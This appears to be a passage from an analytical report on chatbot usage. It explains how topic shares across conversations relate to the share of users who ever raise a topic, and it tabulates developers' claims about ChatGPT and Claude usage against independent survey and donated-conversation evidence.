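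If each of a person's conversations has a probability p of being about some subject, the chance that at least one of n conversations is about it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A topic that makes up a small share of conversations can still involve a large share of users. Bilal and colleagues found that 5.1% of American conversations concerned financial services, but 50% of users had at least one such conversation. If each conversation had an independent 5.1% chance of concerning financial services, a person would have a roughly even chance of raising the subject within 13 conversations.

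Users also differ a great deal. The Americans in this panel averaged 117 conversations each. If every one of them had had that many, with the same 5.1% chance of discussing financial services in each conversation, then by the formula more than 99% would have discussed the subject at least once. Only 50% did, so many people must have had far fewer conversations than the average or hardly ever asked about money. A survey that asks only whether someone has ever discussed a subject can't distinguish people who rarely discuss it from people who discuss it every day.

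The same caution applies to figures for work. Pew found that 38% of employed American adults use chatbots for work tasks, while Rijo's figures from Signals put work at 32.2% of requests on ChatGPT's consumer plans. The two percentages are close only by coincidence, because the first is a share of workers, including those who use any chatbot for work only occasionally, and the second is a share of requests. The first could rise while the second fell if more people began using chatbots for work but their requests about other things grew faster than their requests about work.

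Survey answers can also be wrong. Maheux and colleagues cite research showing that most people can't accurately report what they do online, and some will hide embarrassing uses. Researchers who have both survey answers and chat histories from the same people, as with InVivoGPT, could measure how often the two conflict. That would help them decide how far to trust surveys of people who won't share their chats.

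### Which claims have independent support?

OpenAI said in summarising its 2025 study that most conversations concern everyday tasks and that the gender gap among users is shrinking. Independent evidence supports the first claim fairly well, but very little of it concerns the second. The table compares the developers' other main claims with independent data. "Corroborated" means that those data agree with a claim, though they come from volunteers and may also be biased.

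| Developer's claim | Independent evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Most use of ChatGPT's consumer plans isn't for work | 79% of donated conversations in four countries weren't for work | Corroborated |
| Practical guidance, information and writing are the main uses of ChatGPT | They make up 72% of the same donated conversations | Corroborated |
| ChatGPT users ask for information or advice more often than they request a piece of work | True of the donors in all four countries | Corroborated |
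| Programming is a small part of consumer ChatGPT use | 7.6% in India, the highest of the four countries | Corroborated |
| Work's share of ChatGPT messages fell by 20 points in the year to June 2025 | Almost no change since mid-2024 among donors in India, Nigeria and Pakistan | Contradicted for these donors; untested elsewhere |
| Relationships and personal reflection make up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages | Emotional support appears in about 4.4% of the Rutgers panel's conversations | Contradicted only if 1.9% is taken to cover all emotional use |
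| More than a billion people use ChatGPT | 44% of American adults in Pew's survey | Plausible for the United States; untested worldwide |
| Women slightly outnumber men among ChatGPT users | Only samples whose gender mix depends on who volunteered | Untested |
| People under 26 send nearly half of adults' ChatGPT messages | None | Untested |
| Computer and mathematical tasks make up over a third of Claude.ai conversations | 946 publicly shared Claude conversations, with different categories | Untested |
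| Claude succeeds in 67% of Claude.ai conversations | Publicly shared conversations, which probably went unusually well | Untested |
| 45% of Claude.ai conversations are automation | None | Untested |
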